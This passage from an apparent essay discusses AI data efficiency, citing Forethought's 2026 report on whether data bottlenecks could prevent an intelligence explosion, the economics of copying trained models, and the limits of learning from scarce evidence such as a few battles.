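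Copying a trained model spreads the cost of its slow learning across all the copies. If it costs $1 billion to collect the data for a job and train a model to do it, a million copies cost $1,000 each, but for a job that only 50 people do, each copy costs $20 million. Copies can also pool their experience. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calculates that 1,000 workers who recorded their screens and surroundings for four months would produce about 300 years of experience. That would be enough for a machine that needs 100 times as much practice as a person who learns the job in three years.

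Energy can therefore make up for much of the gap in data efficiency for common work and for work that a computer can check or simulate accurately. This is harder for private work, because companies may refuse to share records that give them an advantage over competitors, and for new fields. Forethought points out that models understand the transformer thanks to millions of human-written explanations and programs, and that no such collection will exist for whatever replaces it. AI could write one, but that would take time and computing.

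Forethought still expects AI to reach human-level data efficiency, by automating AI research and then searching for better learning algorithms. It argues that a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks should work elsewhere, as AlphaZero's did for chess and Go. If so, Kokotajlo's fourth premise is wrong, because AI researchers could search far more cleverly than evolution. But Forethought also thinks a lack of data might significantly delay the first step, automating AI research.

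Energy is least useful when evidence arrives slowly. A machine commanding an army against a new weapon may have only three battles to learn from. A simulation would help only if someone already knew how the weapon worked. A million copies of the machine would all study the same three battles. More computing would let them consider more explanations and plan for each, but beyond that they would have to learn from a handful of examples. GPT-6 Astra can do this in simple games, where it can try an action and see the result at once.
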